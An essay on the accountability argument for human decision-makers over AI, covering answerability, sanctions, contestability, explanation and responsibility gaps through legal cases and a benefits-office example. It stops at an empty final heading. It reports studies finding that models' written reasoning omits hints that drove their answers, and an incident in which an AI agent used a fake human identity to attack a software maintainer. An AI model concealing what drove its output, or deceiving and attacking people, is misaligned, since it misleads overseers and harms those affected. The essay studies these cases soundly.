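# Answerability and Contestability: The Accountability Argument for Human Decision-Makers

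## The accountability argument and its parts

Defenders of the accountability argument hold that a human should make, or at least answer for, decisions about people (who gets a benefit, a job, a loan or parole), even where an AI system would make fewer mistakes. They reason that an institution needs someone who can give reasons for its decisions, be questioned and penalised for them, and hear appeals.

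Lawmakers already ask for human involvement in many places. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with narrow exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. According to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), human review is fast becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States, on the assumption that accountability survives as long as a person looks at the output.

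Critics think such rules lead to avoidable deaths and waste money. The legal scholar Orly Lobel argues in *Automation Rights* (2024) that lawmakers insist on a human most firmly where the stakes are highest, which is where extra errors do the most harm. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill to require a human safety operator in self-driving trucks. Lobel approves of the governor's veto, partly because a trucker's power to override the system could make the roads less safe. She wants the law to include a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, wherever it outperforms people. *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), published in The Regulatory Review, summarises the legal scholar Aziz Huq's case against a right to a human decision. Huq holds that the state owes people a better decision, even if a machine has to make it.

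Defenders of human decision-makers can make the accountability argument without disputing that an automated system is more accurate. The argument concerns what else an institution owes the people it turns down. Suppose a woman loses her housing benefit because of a decision by a system that is right 96 times in 100. On this view, she may have a complaint even if the decision was correct, because nobody can tell her why, nobody has to listen to her objection, and nobody stands to lose anything over how the decision was made.

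The accountability argument differs from the claim that humans catch the machine's errors. Experiments can refute that claim, and *Humanwashing* (2026), following the scholar Ben Green, treats it as an assumption that its proponents have not examined. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles that a regulator might have in mind for a human. Besides correcting the system, these include justifying its decisions, protecting the dignity of those affected, carrying liability or censure, slowing the process down and saving jobs. They point out that several of these roles have nothing to do with accuracy, so a regulator may want a human present even if that makes performance somewhat worse.

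### Accountability as a relation

"Accountability" often means little more than good conduct. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens criticized this loose usage and proposed a narrow definition that much later writing on AI has adopted. He defined accountability as a relation between an actor, which may be one official or a whole agency, and a forum, which may be a court, a tribunal, a regulator, a parliament, an employer, or the person affected. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

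Each element excludes something. A press release does not count as accountability, because it goes to the public at large and nobody can question whoever issued it. Control alone does not count either. A minister who changes a benefits rule by decree controls what officials do, but neither the minister nor the officials have explained anything to anyone.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) illustrates the parts of accountability with Magna Carta, the 1215 charter that limited the English king's power. Clause 61 had the barons elect twenty-five of their number. Four of them could take a complaint to the king or his chief justice and demand redress, backed by the armed force of the rest. The barons were the forum, the complaint opened the questioning, and the threat of war was the consequence.

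Scholars disagree about whether that last element is essential. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough to make a relation one of accountability. Bovens sides with those who require the possibility of a sanction, though not its use, because without it the actor merely volunteers information. He nevertheless prefers the milder phrase "may face consequences", which leaves room for rewards, ruined reputations, and ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but often secure redress. The forum that judges the actor need not be the body that punishes it. An audit office, for example, exposes waste and leaves parliament to press the minister about it. Kun is stricter and holds that there is no accountability without a sanction.

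It is often harder to say who the actor is. In a large organisation so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider can seldom tell who did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. He describes four ways in which forums deal with it. They can treat the organisation as a single body and fine or sue it. They can call the person at the top, as a parliament calls a minister to answer for officials the minister has never met. They can hold any member answerable for the whole organisation's conduct, which Bovens thinks is hard to square with ordinary ideas of guilt. Or they can judge each individual on his or her own contribution, as a disciplinary tribunal judges a doctor. Bovens finds this individual approach morally far more adequate when punishment is at issue. All four were in use before decisions were automated, and much of the dispute about AI is over which of them is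 adequate when software makes the decisions.

### Answerability, sanctionability and contestability

The argument relies mainly on three narrower notions. *Answerability* is the part of accountability that requires someone to give reasons for a decision and respond to questions about it. *Sanctionability* is being open to consequences for how one decided, such as dismissal, a fine or public censure. *Contestability* is the real ability of the person affected by a decision (the decision subject) to challenge it and have it changed if it is wrong.

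A person can be answerable for a harm without being to blame for it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) holds that others may demand reasons from someone who is answerable, but that blame is fitting only if she can neither justify nor excuse what she did. An honest answer can still be inadequate. In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, Loi and Spielkamp (2021) imagine a public recruiter who uses software to rank candidates. When asked why she used it, she truthfully says that time was short and the tool looked like the fairest option. Because she was poorly trained, she does not know that it does not work for the post she is filling. They conclude that accountability has failed here, even though a human took part and answered truthfully.

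Bovens's definition does not list contestability separately. He counts a forum's power to block or amend a decision among the possible consequences, but that forum may be a parliament, and its intervention may not help the person whose claim failed. Loi and Spielkamp class contestation as a form of answerability. It is better to separate the two, since each can occur without the other. An office can explain a refusal and decline to reopen it, and a tribunal can overturn a decision that nobody explained.

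Juries are an awkward case for answerability. In common-law courts, jurors give no reasons for their verdict, and nobody may punish them for it. A convicted defendant can still appeal, and a higher court can quash the conviction, so the verdict is contestable even though the people who reached it are neither answerable nor sanctionable. Some other human decisions also typically come without any stated justification. Huq's examples, as The Regulatory Review reports them, include police street stops and the US Supreme Court's refusals to hear a case. A defender of the accountability argument can reply that somebody in the institution does answer, because the judge instructs the jury in open court and the appeal court publishes its reasons. But if someone other than the deciders may give the account in a jury trial, it is harder to insist that this is unacceptable when the decider is an AI system.

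Liability, the legal duty to pay or bear a penalty for harm, can exist without answerability. Suppose a delivery firm's van hits a cyclist and the firm's insurer settles. The cyclist has her money, but neither the firm nor the insurer has told her whether anybody checked the brakes. If the firm's premium barely changes, the payment also gives the firm little reason to behave differently. Liability can still form part of an accountability relation, since Bovens lists civil remedies among the consequences an actor may face.

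An algorithm can be fully transparent even if nobody can challenge its results. For example, a city could publish the complete code it uses to allot school places, so that every parent can work out why a child got the second-choice school, but give no official the power to change the result. Bovens calls openness a prerequisite for accountability but not sufficient for it, because openness need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Loi and Spielkamp also distinguish information that an organisation merely has in a form it could pass on from information that an outsider has a right to obtain.

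Explainability, the property of a system whose outputs people can trace and understand, is the notion that technical writers most often put in accountability's place. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), which presents a system called VERDICT for matching patients to clinical trials, defines an accountable decision-maker as a function:

DECIDE(*y*, *x*, Π) = (*d*, γ, ρ, δ)

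The inputs are the trial's entry conditions *y*, the patient's case *x* and a set of policies Π. The output *d* is "eligible" or "ineligible". The system also returns a trace γ of the logical steps from inputs to decision, the assumptions ρ that the decision depends on, and the pivotal conditions δ, which are the facts that would flip the result if they changed. The definition requires at least one pivotal condition for every decision. Few human officials could provide as much. But the definition includes no forum, duty to respond, judgment or consequence, so a system could satisfy it even if nobody consulted its output. The output would be very good material for an account, but someone would still have to give that account.

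### The five premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Institutions that decide people's claims owe those people accountability.
2. Accountability takes reasons, questioning, sanction and appeal.
3. An AI system cannot fill these roles: it cannot give reasons that count, respond to questions, bear a sanction or hear an appeal.
4. Developers, records and automated appeals cannot fill them either.
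5. The gain in accountability is worth the accuracy lost.

Therefore a human must take part.

The first premise has two different grounds. Kun's is that people need protection from powerful agents whose workings they cannot see, and a forum with sanctions steers those agents towards better conduct. Loi and Spielkamp add a ground that does not depend on results. They imagine a company whose chief executive is a wiser social thinker than anyone in government, and whose software applies sounder principles than the ones the administration ordered. The community ends up better off, but they call this a benign technocracy and deny that it is democratic self-government. The choice of ground matters later, because a better decision-maker might make accountability redundant if accountability is a means to good decisions, whereas accuracy can at most outweigh it if citizens are entitled to it. The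 democratic ground also covers only public bodies, so someone who wants a bank or a private employer to keep human decision-makers needs a different one.

The second premise combines separate demands for reasons, appeal and sanctions. A person might accept the demands for reasons and appeal but care little about sanctions, or the reverse, and each demand calls for a different kind of substitute for the human decision-maker. A record of inputs and outputs might supply material for reasons, but it cannot be fired as a sanction.

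Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) support the third premise in *No One to Blame*. They argue that nobody can usefully sue or imprison an AI system, and that it feels no remorse. In their view, being accountable is a status, like being a company director, that institutions give to those they expect to justify their conduct, submit to judgment and bear consequences. They argue that AI systems lack the capacities this status requires, and that better engineering or regulation will not supply them. Their framework draws on fifteen papers and twenty-seven interviews with AI professionals, so it describes how scholars and practitioners reason about accountability but does not measure how often accountability fails. The argument is strongest on sanctions and weaker on reasons, since current AI systems produce many explanations, though their value is uncertain. Philosophers who write about responsibility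 gaps, which are harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed, also start from AI systems' inability to be held accountable.

Even if the third premise is true, it may not matter much, because Kun's forum can put its questions about the AI to a responsible party instead of the software itself. A manager reviews the developers, voters judge the politicians who bought the system, and a regulator audits the company. The argument therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise, which has to exclude the developer (the organisation that builds the system), the deployer (the organisation that uses it to make or prepare decisions), audit trails (the stored records of how each decision came about) and automated appeals. Yet courts and regulators already hold whole organisations to account, because they then don't have to find a guilty individual.

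In defence of the fourth premise, Nguyen and colleagues use Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that absorbs blame so that nobody can find an actor to hold answerable. They applied twenty diagnostic questions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and found that it met seventeen of their twenty conditions for unaccountability. In one incident, the agent used a constructed human identity to attack a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its contribution, and its operator remained unidentifiable. The case is striking, but a government office is much easier to identify than an anonymous operator. Accountability sinks also arise where humans make the decisions, as in dense bureaucracies, the other standard example.

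The fifth premise compares humans with machines, and Lobel complains that people throughout the debate make this comparison badly. She wants the two compared on performance, access, opacity, the ease of tracing failures, the prospects for improvement, and liability. Three of these (opacity, traceability and liability) concern accountability, but she denies that humans automatically do better on them. A fair version of the premise therefore has to compare the accountability that real officials provide, with their queues and form letters, with what a real automated office could provide. In favor of human officials, Bovens observes that those who expect to face a forum adjust their conduct beforehand, so accountability may also make later decisions more accurate.

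### A running example

In an invented case, a benefits office makes 100,000 decisions a year. Its officers get 8 per cent of them wrong, and an AI system would get 4 per cent wrong. Every error denies the benefit to someone entitled to it. The officers therefore wrongly refuse 8,000 people a year, and the system would wrongly refuse 4,000. Keeping the officers would wrongly deny 4,000 more people their benefit each year, before any appeal.

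The example is simpler than any real office. Its error rates are known, whereas a real office can count only its reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that change on appeal, which depends on who appeals. The example also keeps the error rates fixed, so it leaves out any learning under scrutiny. And the 4,000 people the system wrongly refuses need not be among the 8,000 the officers wrongly refuse. Some of them would have got their money from an officer, so switching to the AI system halves the number of wrongful refusals but creates new ones, and the people newly refused could fairly ask for an account.

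Michigan's experience shows why the invented office has to have a machine that errs less than people do. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to find fraud. As Crootof and colleagues recount, it sent automated questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check. If no reply came, it charged them with fraud and began to take their wages and tax refunds, with no human involved. An audit later found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a human had reviewed the case. With error rates like these, accuracy alone is reason enough to want a person back in the process. The accountability argument is needed only where the machine errs less.

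### Three conclusions

"A human must take part" can mean at least three things, which permit different amounts of automation. A *deciding human* makes each individual decision, with or without AI advice. A *reviewing human* reconsiders a decision after the decision subject challenges it. An *answering official* is a named person who answers for the use of the system without making the individual decisions.

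| Conclusion | What it rules out | Wrongful refusals a year in the invented office |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding human | Solely automated decisions, in which no human is meaningfully involved before they take effect | 8,000, unless AI advice changes the officers' error rate |
| Reviewing human | Appeals that only a machine hears | 4,000, less those put right on review |
| Answering official | A system for which nobody in particular answers | 4,000 |

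The strongest conclusion does not entail the others, since an officer could decide every claim in an office that allows no appeal and whose director never explains its record to anyone. The conclusions also require different sacrifices, so the fifth premise is really three separate premises. Someone might think accountability is worth 4,000 wrongful refusals a year, or only the salaries of a review team.

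*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a common taxonomy that covers similar ground. Humans in the loop approve each decision, humans on the loop monitor and step in on exceptions, and humans over the loop set objectives and check aggregate performance. A deciding human is in the loop, and an answering official is roughly over it. The reviewing human has no counterpart, because a monitor on the loop picks out the exceptions, while a reviewer hears the cases that claimants bring, including ones that no monitor would have flagged.

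US legislators have not settled on one role for the human decision-maker. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* surveyed US bills and found that some forbid businesses to rely "solely" on AI, while some require a human to be the "final" decision-maker. Others call for "oversight" or "meaningful review", often without making clear whether the human decides from the start or only on appeal.

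A signature alone is not enough for any of the three. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgment, is part of the decision chain but not an overseer. Such a person is a *nominal reviewer*, someone who signs off decisions without the time, information or authority to change them. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) sets a similar test for those higher up, who must be able to see the relevant uncertainty and to alter, limit or refuse what they authorise, but need not reconstruct every operation of the model.

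Even if all five premises are true, they do not establish the strongest conclusion, that a human must make each of the 100,000 decisions. A human reviewer can give reasons and hear an appeal, and an official who answers for the decisions can face a parliament and lose her job, as ministers occasionally do over acts that were not their own. A defender of that conclusion also needs the premise that whoever made a decision must be the one to account for it. The most natural support for this premise is that an officer who refused a claim knows why and can say so, in a way that nobody can on behalf of an AI system.

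## Can a human give better reasons than an AI?

People want reasons for more than one purpose, and an official who serves one well may serve another badly. A comparison of officials with AI systems therefore has to start with those purposes.

### What reasons do in law and administration

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), observes that a reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. A doctor who says she prescribed a statin because the patient had high cholesterol implies that she has some reason to prescribe it to every patient with high cholesterol, though other considerations may outweigh that reason. A court that gives a reason likewise announces something close to a rule, and people expect the court to follow it in later cases. Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise.

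Suppose the invented benefits office runs a scheme that requires six months' residence, and an officer refuses a woman because she has lived in the area for only four. She now knows what she would have to prove to overturn the refusal. If the officer then approves her neighbour, who has also lived there for four months, she has a complaint that she could not have made if the officer had given no reason.

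Courts sometimes break the commitments they make by giving reasons. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court held that state courts could not enforce racially restrictive covenants on property, because enforcement would turn private discrimination into state action. The Court later declined to apply that reason when owners used trespass laws against sit-in demonstrators. Critics could call this unprincipled because the Court did not follow its own reason. Fear of such commitments also leads judges to give narrower reasons than they could.

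Reasons also let other people check a decision. *Reasoned Administration* (Mashaw, 2007) traces this use through American and European administrative law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about welfare payments, the Supreme Court held that the official must decide only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and should state reasons to show that he did. In *Heylens* (1987), the European Court of Justice similarly held that a worker must learn the grounds for a refusal that affects his right of free movement, so that he can judge whether going to court is worthwhile.

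On this account, reasons are only a means of reducing error. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the leading American case on fair procedure, explicitly treats safeguards this way, weighing how much a safeguard reduces the risk of error against the burden it places on the government. A benefits agency with a very accurate system could cite *Eldridge* to argue that its claimants need fewer reasons.

Mashaw thinks the courts have missed the more basic point, that officials who coerce people without giving reasons treat them as objects of state power and deny their standing as citizens who can reason for themselves. That would be true even if every decision were correct and nobody could appeal. He finds some support in the treaty then governing the European Community, which required reasons for general regulations although nobody had a right to judicial review of all of them. If he is right, officials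 must give reasons even for accurate decisions, but that does not settle whether a human has to write them.

*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) argues that reasons need to come from a human, because much of the value of giving reasons lies in its effect on the person who gives them. Someone who expects to write a justification works more slowly, worries about what colleagues and reviewers will think, and leans towards decisions she can defend. A predictive model is under no such pressure. The paper concludes that explanations aimed at the people a system affects fail to improve decisions, secure due process or respect human agency. They are effective at increasing the decider's authority, which the paper considers dangerous because a persuasive explanation can make people accept a decision they ought to contest.

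Their verdict on due process seems too harsh. An applicant who learns that the system counted four months' residence can send in a lease showing seven, whether a person or an AI wrote the letter. Their point about the effect on the decider is more convincing, because that effect does require a decider who cares what others think.

### Cause, justification and commitment

When the woman with four months' residence asks why she lost, she could be asking for a cause, a justification or a commitment. The *cause* is whatever produced the refusal, which in an automated office might be a pattern in her data that has nothing to do with residence. A *justification* shows that the refusal is right under the rules and the facts. A *commitment* is somebody's promise to stand by that justification, treat like cases the same way, and change the decision if the justification turns out to be false.

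American courts look for a justification that the official stated before the lawsuit, and seldom ask whether it was what actually moved him. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Secretary of Transportation had approved a highway route without saying why. When opponents sued, he and other officials explained the decision in affidavits. The Supreme Court dismissed these as "post hoc" rationalizations and sent the case back for a proper inquiry. But as Mashaw explains, an earlier case, *United States v. Morgan* (1941), generally stops courts from probing an official's mind when there is a statement of reasons from the time of the decision, unless there is a special showing of corruption or bad faith.

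Explanation tools concentrate on what caused an output. Some estimate which inputs weighed most. Others produce counterfactuals, which state what would have had to be different for the result to change, such as "you would have qualified with £500 less in savings". In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk grants that a correct counterfactual helps a person get what she wants. But she points out that it also gives the state more power over that person, who has to trust the counterfactual without learning the reasons for the decision or how reliable the procedure was. She imagines a child-protection system that tells parents to give up alcohol or move house if they want to keep their child. The parents could hardly refuse, and they would have no way to question whether moving house had anything to do with the child's safety.

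Someone can know exactly what caused a decision and still not know whether it was justified. In 2025 the US State Department began to use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. Within about six weeks, 1,400 visas had reportedly been revoked. Pamuk asks whether it would help if the department disclosed the phrases that its tool weighs most heavily. The list would explain much about why the tool flagged a post, but not whether those phrases show support for terrorism or whether a post should lead to a student losing her visa. She wants officials to justify the whole system in public, by standards that citizens have settled politically, and to make clear who is responsible for how it distributes benefits and burdens.

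A language model's written rationale reads like a justification and may be a good one. But the model has no authority to bind the office, and the next applicant can't hold it to what it wrote last week.

| Source of the reasons | Cause | Justification | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation tool | Partial, and better for simple models | Only if someone connects the inputs to the rules | None |
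| Language model's written rationale | Unreliable | Often plausible, but someone must check it | None, unless the office adopts it |
| Human official | Unreliable | Yes, given training, time and the file | Yes, within the official's authority |

The two entries "unreliable" are the subject of a long dispute.

### Is there a double standard?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics demand more of algorithms than of people. When a judge explains a sentence, people accept an account of her beliefs and goals without asking what her neurons were doing. The paper argues that the same kind of explanation should be enough for a machine.

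Psychologists have produced plenty of evidence for this side. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the one furthest to the right. None mentioned position when they explained their choice, and nearly all denied it had mattered when the experimenters suggested it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographed faces, asked which was more attractive, and sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. People missed most of the swaps and went on to explain why they had preferred a face they had turned down.

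Neither experiment involved officials applying rules to a file. A residence requirement limits how a decision can be explained far more than taste in faces does. Judges may be a closer comparison. According to Schauer, the Legal Realists, an American school of legal thought, held that a judge typically sees the right outcome immediately and then looks for law to support it. He thinks it is close to conventional wisdom that judicial opinions present choices as if earlier cases had compelled them.

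But judges also speak of judgments that "will not write", meaning that the judge reached a conclusion and then found she couldn't defend it on paper. Reasons written after a decision can therefore still stop a bad decision, provided the person writing them is willing to change her mind when she can't justify it.

Three replies to Zerilli and colleagues take different positions. *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2022) accepts that there is a double standard and defends it in certain situations, such as automated transport. An engineer who has to stop a car from misreading road signs needs to know how the software processed the image, not what the car was "trying" to do. This is a good argument for giving engineers that information, but a much weaker one for the claim that a benefits applicant needs it too.

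Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI Lacks Regulative Reasons*, argues that humans and machines are not equally opaque. When people give a reason, they often adjust their conduct to fit it. An officer who has told one applicant that four months of residence is too short will tend to check the residence date in the next file, partly because she has said that it matters. Her explanation therefore becomes more accurate after she gives it. An AI explanation tool does not change the system it describes in this way, but people may read its output as if it did.

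Maclure (2021), in *AI, Explainability and Public Reason*, objects that the comparison is between isolated minds. Human reasoning in public bodies involves colleagues, procedures and courts of appeal, which correct some of the mistakes individuals make about themselves. He argues that organisations that automate decisions should be legally required to show that they can explain and justify their decisions.

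Peters's argument gives the accountability argument its strongest support, because it explains why a person's reason could be a commitment rather than just a description. But it is an empirical claim that probably holds better for some officials than others. An officer who picks a standard paragraph from a menu and never hears from the applicant again has little occasion to hold herself to the reasons it gives. *Shelley* suggests that even a court under intense scrutiny may not hold itself to its stated reasons.

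An office can also use other means to make a machine's decisions match the reasons stated in its letters. If the letters give four months' residence as the decisive reason, staff can rerun ten thousand old files with the length of residence changed to seven months and count how many refusals become approvals. Where the refusals persist, the stated reason was wrong, and the office can correct the system or the letters. No one can rerun a human officer's decisions this way, so the machine has a real advantage on consistency, though somebody has to want the test done and act on the result. Maclure's point about institutions therefore counts against the strongest form of the human requirement, since the office can commit to its stated reasons and keep that commitment without a human writing each letter.

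### Do a model's written reasons match what drove its output?

Many language models now produce a long passage of reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning showed what caused the answer, an office could read it to find out why a claim failed. Researchers test whether it does by introducing something that influences the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent across thirteen reasoning tasks. They explained their answers on other grounds and did not mention the pattern.

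In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) asked models built to reason at length multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint led a model to switch to the hinted answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in 25 per cent of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 per cent. The benefits office would face the same problem if a caseworker's stray note that a claimant "seems evasive" changed the result and the written rationale cited only the residence rule.

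AI explanations look much better in a different test. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and argued fluently for each. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, but 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

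The same model therefore did very well on the paired questions, which test whether it contradicts itself, and badly on the hints, which test whether it reports what influenced it. Consistency is relevant to treating like cases alike, but someone who suspects discrimination needs to know what influenced the decision, and a consistent model can still leave that out.

Developers have since replaced the models behind these figures, so the figures are a poor guide to the rate in a system an agency might buy in late 2026. The planted hints are also artificial. Still, the results show that fluent reasoning is not evidence of a complete account, and an agency could run both tests on its own system before relying on the letters it writes. A fair comparison with people would plant the same stray notes in officers' files and see how often their refusal letters mention them. The stocking experiment gives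 little reason to expect the officers to do well.

### Justifiable AI, and explanations for the person who answers

Some philosophers conclude that we should ask AI systems to explain why a decision is correct, if it is, rather than what caused it. The explanation would not have to match how the system reached the decision. One design would add a second model that argues for the first model's recommendation from the evidence and the relevant values.

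Their case is strongest in medicine. A man with cancer might feel that meals with his community make life worth living. Chemotherapy might prolong his life but would ruin his enjoyment of food. His doctor leans towards chemotherapy, and the system recommends palliative care. A ranking of the variables that influenced the recommendation would not help either of them much, but an argument that connects the side effects to what he cares about would let both see whether the recommendation is right.

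Critics object that only reliability matters and that supplying an argument adds nothing. They say a sensible person would follow a system that is right 99 times in 100 over one that supplies arguments but is right 80 times. Defenders answer that the argument may contain a fact showing that the more reliable system is wrong in this case. They admit that a bad argument may persuade people, but regard that as a separate problem from whether a good argument justifies a decision.

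A public office would find it hard to keep the two problems apart. The invented system wrongly refuses 4,000 people a year, and a second model that always produces an argument would send each of them a plausible letter. A doctor and patient can inspect the argument together and both want the right answer, but a claimant reads it alone, and the office has an interest in her believing it. The Supreme Court was suspicious of the affidavits in *Overton Park* for much the same reason, since a party that has already decided can usually find a justification.

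Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, suggests that where nobody can understand how a system works inside, people should at least have a way to challenge its outputs. That seems right as a fallback, but the *Heylens* court's point still applies, since a person who doesn't know the grounds of a refusal can't easily tell whether a challenge is worth the trouble.

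In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) would direct explanations to the human decision-maker. They imagine a personnel manager, Herbert, whose company uses software to rank job applicants. The software ranks April, a Black woman, last, and her race and sex may have influenced the ranking. If the process is fully automated, there may be nobody April can fittingly blame. They argue that decisions like this often need a human to make the final choice, partly because the prospect of blame gives that person a motive to be careful.

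But it isn't fair to blame Herbert for what he had no way of knowing. If he follows an unexplained ranking, he may be responsible for rejecting April without being responsible for discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues therefore hold that he needs an explanation of the recommendation, preferably with the kind of reasons a person would give. He needs it most when he disagrees with the recommendation. Suppose the software has used information he lacks, and he knows something that wasn't in its data. Without an explanation he can't combine the two, and he may make a terrible choice for which it would be wrong to blame him.

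This proposal gives the human a clearer job than most do, and it also shows why justifiability alone is not enough. If the software marked April down for her race and a second model then supplied a respectable argument about management experience, Herbert could repeat that argument in good faith and be wrong about what had happened. He needs a justification to decide well, and he also needs at least some access to the cause of the ranking to detect discrimination. Rerunning the ranking with April's race changed would detect it better than any written explanation, but one manager with one file is badly placed to run that test, so his employer would have to do it.

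### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada's employment department has planned to use a Google cloud service to cut the time for a ruling on an unemployment appeal from three hours to five minutes, according to press reports quoted by the legal scholar Frank Pasquale (2025) in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* The model would take the hearing transcript and the documents in evidence, and recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. At least one referee, the official who rules on the appeal, would then review the recommendation. Referees would sign and issue the recommendations they agreed with and revise the others, and the department would investigate any discrepancy.

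The signature supplies the commitment, since it makes the ruling the referee's own and binding on the department. The draft may well supply a sound justification, but the ruling is no longer a reliable account of how the referee reached the result, because the text existed before the referee had a view. A court that followed *Morgan* might not object, because the referee signed a statement of reasons at the time of the decision and there is usually no ground for inquiring further.

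Errors of fact are the more immediate danger. *Goldberg* requires the decision to rest on evidence from the hearing, and a model may misread a transcript or invent a detail. Experts quoted in the press warn that a Nevada district court can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's, so an invented finding that a hurried referee signed might survive an appeal to the courts. Staff of two US federal judges have already used generative AI to draft orders that misquoted state law and mentioned people who had no part in the case.

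The time saving makes it doubtful that referees check the drafts carefully. An hour of testimony runs to roughly 9,000 words, which takes more than half an hour to read at an ordinary pace. If the five minutes include the review, the referee can't be reading the transcript, though a referee who had conducted the hearing could check the draft against memory. Under the plan, agreeing also takes less work than disagreeing, because only disagreement leads to an investigation. The investigation could help find faults in the model, but a referee with a backlog would have a reason to avoid it.

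Pasquale has a deeper objection, which would stand even if every draft were accurate. He thinks that in many cases a person must do the thinking as well as sign the result. He rejects the comparison with a law clerk who drafts for a judge, because a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world she has some experience of, whereas a language model predicts the next word and has no felt understanding of what a refusal does to someone. He also relies on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a minister who had to consider people's representations over a sacred site before deciding. The minister had worked from a summary, and the court held that this was not enough, since he had to know what the representations contained and form his own view of them.

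*Tickner* depended on the wording of a particular statute, and American law puts more weight on officials' explanations than on their consideration. Pasquale concedes that a minister need not read every page of a 700-page submission, and that very simple, low-stakes decisions, such as a ticket for running a red light caught on video, may need no more than a computer's description. He accepts that people were signing things without thinking long before AI. Much of the argument from felt understanding is also too broad, because it would condemn a tired referee who copies paragraphs from last month's rulings.

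The *Tickner* rule is more useful for what it would require referees to do. A referee could write down the decisive findings in three or four sentences before opening the model's draft, then have the model add the procedural history and citations. The reasons would then come from the person who heard the claimant, and a later reader could compare them with the draft. Each ruling would take more than five minutes, but probably much less than three hours.

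## Being questioned and sanctioned

A referee who writes her own findings can also face consequences for them. A court may overturn her ruling, her department may discipline her, and an angry claimant may ask why she didn't believe him. An AI system that drafts findings has no job or reputation to lose. Defenders of the accountability argument think this difference matters even when the AI's findings are as good as the referee's.

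### Harm for which nobody is to blame

Matthias (2004) gave the debate its name in *The responsibility gap*. He assumes that it is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible if it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. But a learning machine keeps changing its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and a system that learns by trial and error can't avoid making some errors. In such cases, he argues, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

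Matthias rejects human checking as a way to close the gap in his example of a system that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images. Its designers have tuned it to miss very few cancers, so it tells some healthy people that they are ill. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but Matthias argues that the system exists for places that have no expert, and that if every machine could have one, nobody would need the machine. This is a good answer for a rural clinic but a worse one for the invented benefits office, which already employs people who could check its system.

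The gap also looks smaller in that office because the director knows the error rate. She adopts the system expecting it to wrongly refuse about 4,000 claimants a year, though she can't predict which ones. Nobody controls the individual refusals, but claimants can ask her why she chose the policy that produced them.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias described only one of four gaps:

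- The *culpability gap* is the one he had in mind, where nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm.
- The *moral accountability gap* opens when people can no longer explain their own conduct to each other, as when a doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from an AI system.
- The *public accountability gap* opens when citizens can't get an explanation from a public body. Discretion moves from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees, and private contractors may refuse to disclose how their software works.
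- The *active responsibility gap* concerns duties before any harm occurs. A manager may sincerely believe that her product's effect on people's privacy is not her concern, or soldiers may know their duties but lack the training to carry them out with a new weapon.

Such gaps also arise without AI. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, gives the example of a ferry that sank in the English Channel in March 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found that the company had been extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify individuals who were seriously enough at fault. He defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can assign under the leading theories and how much we strongly intuit should be assigned. On this definition, a gap can exist even where several people are partly to blame.

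### Which gap an answerable human closes

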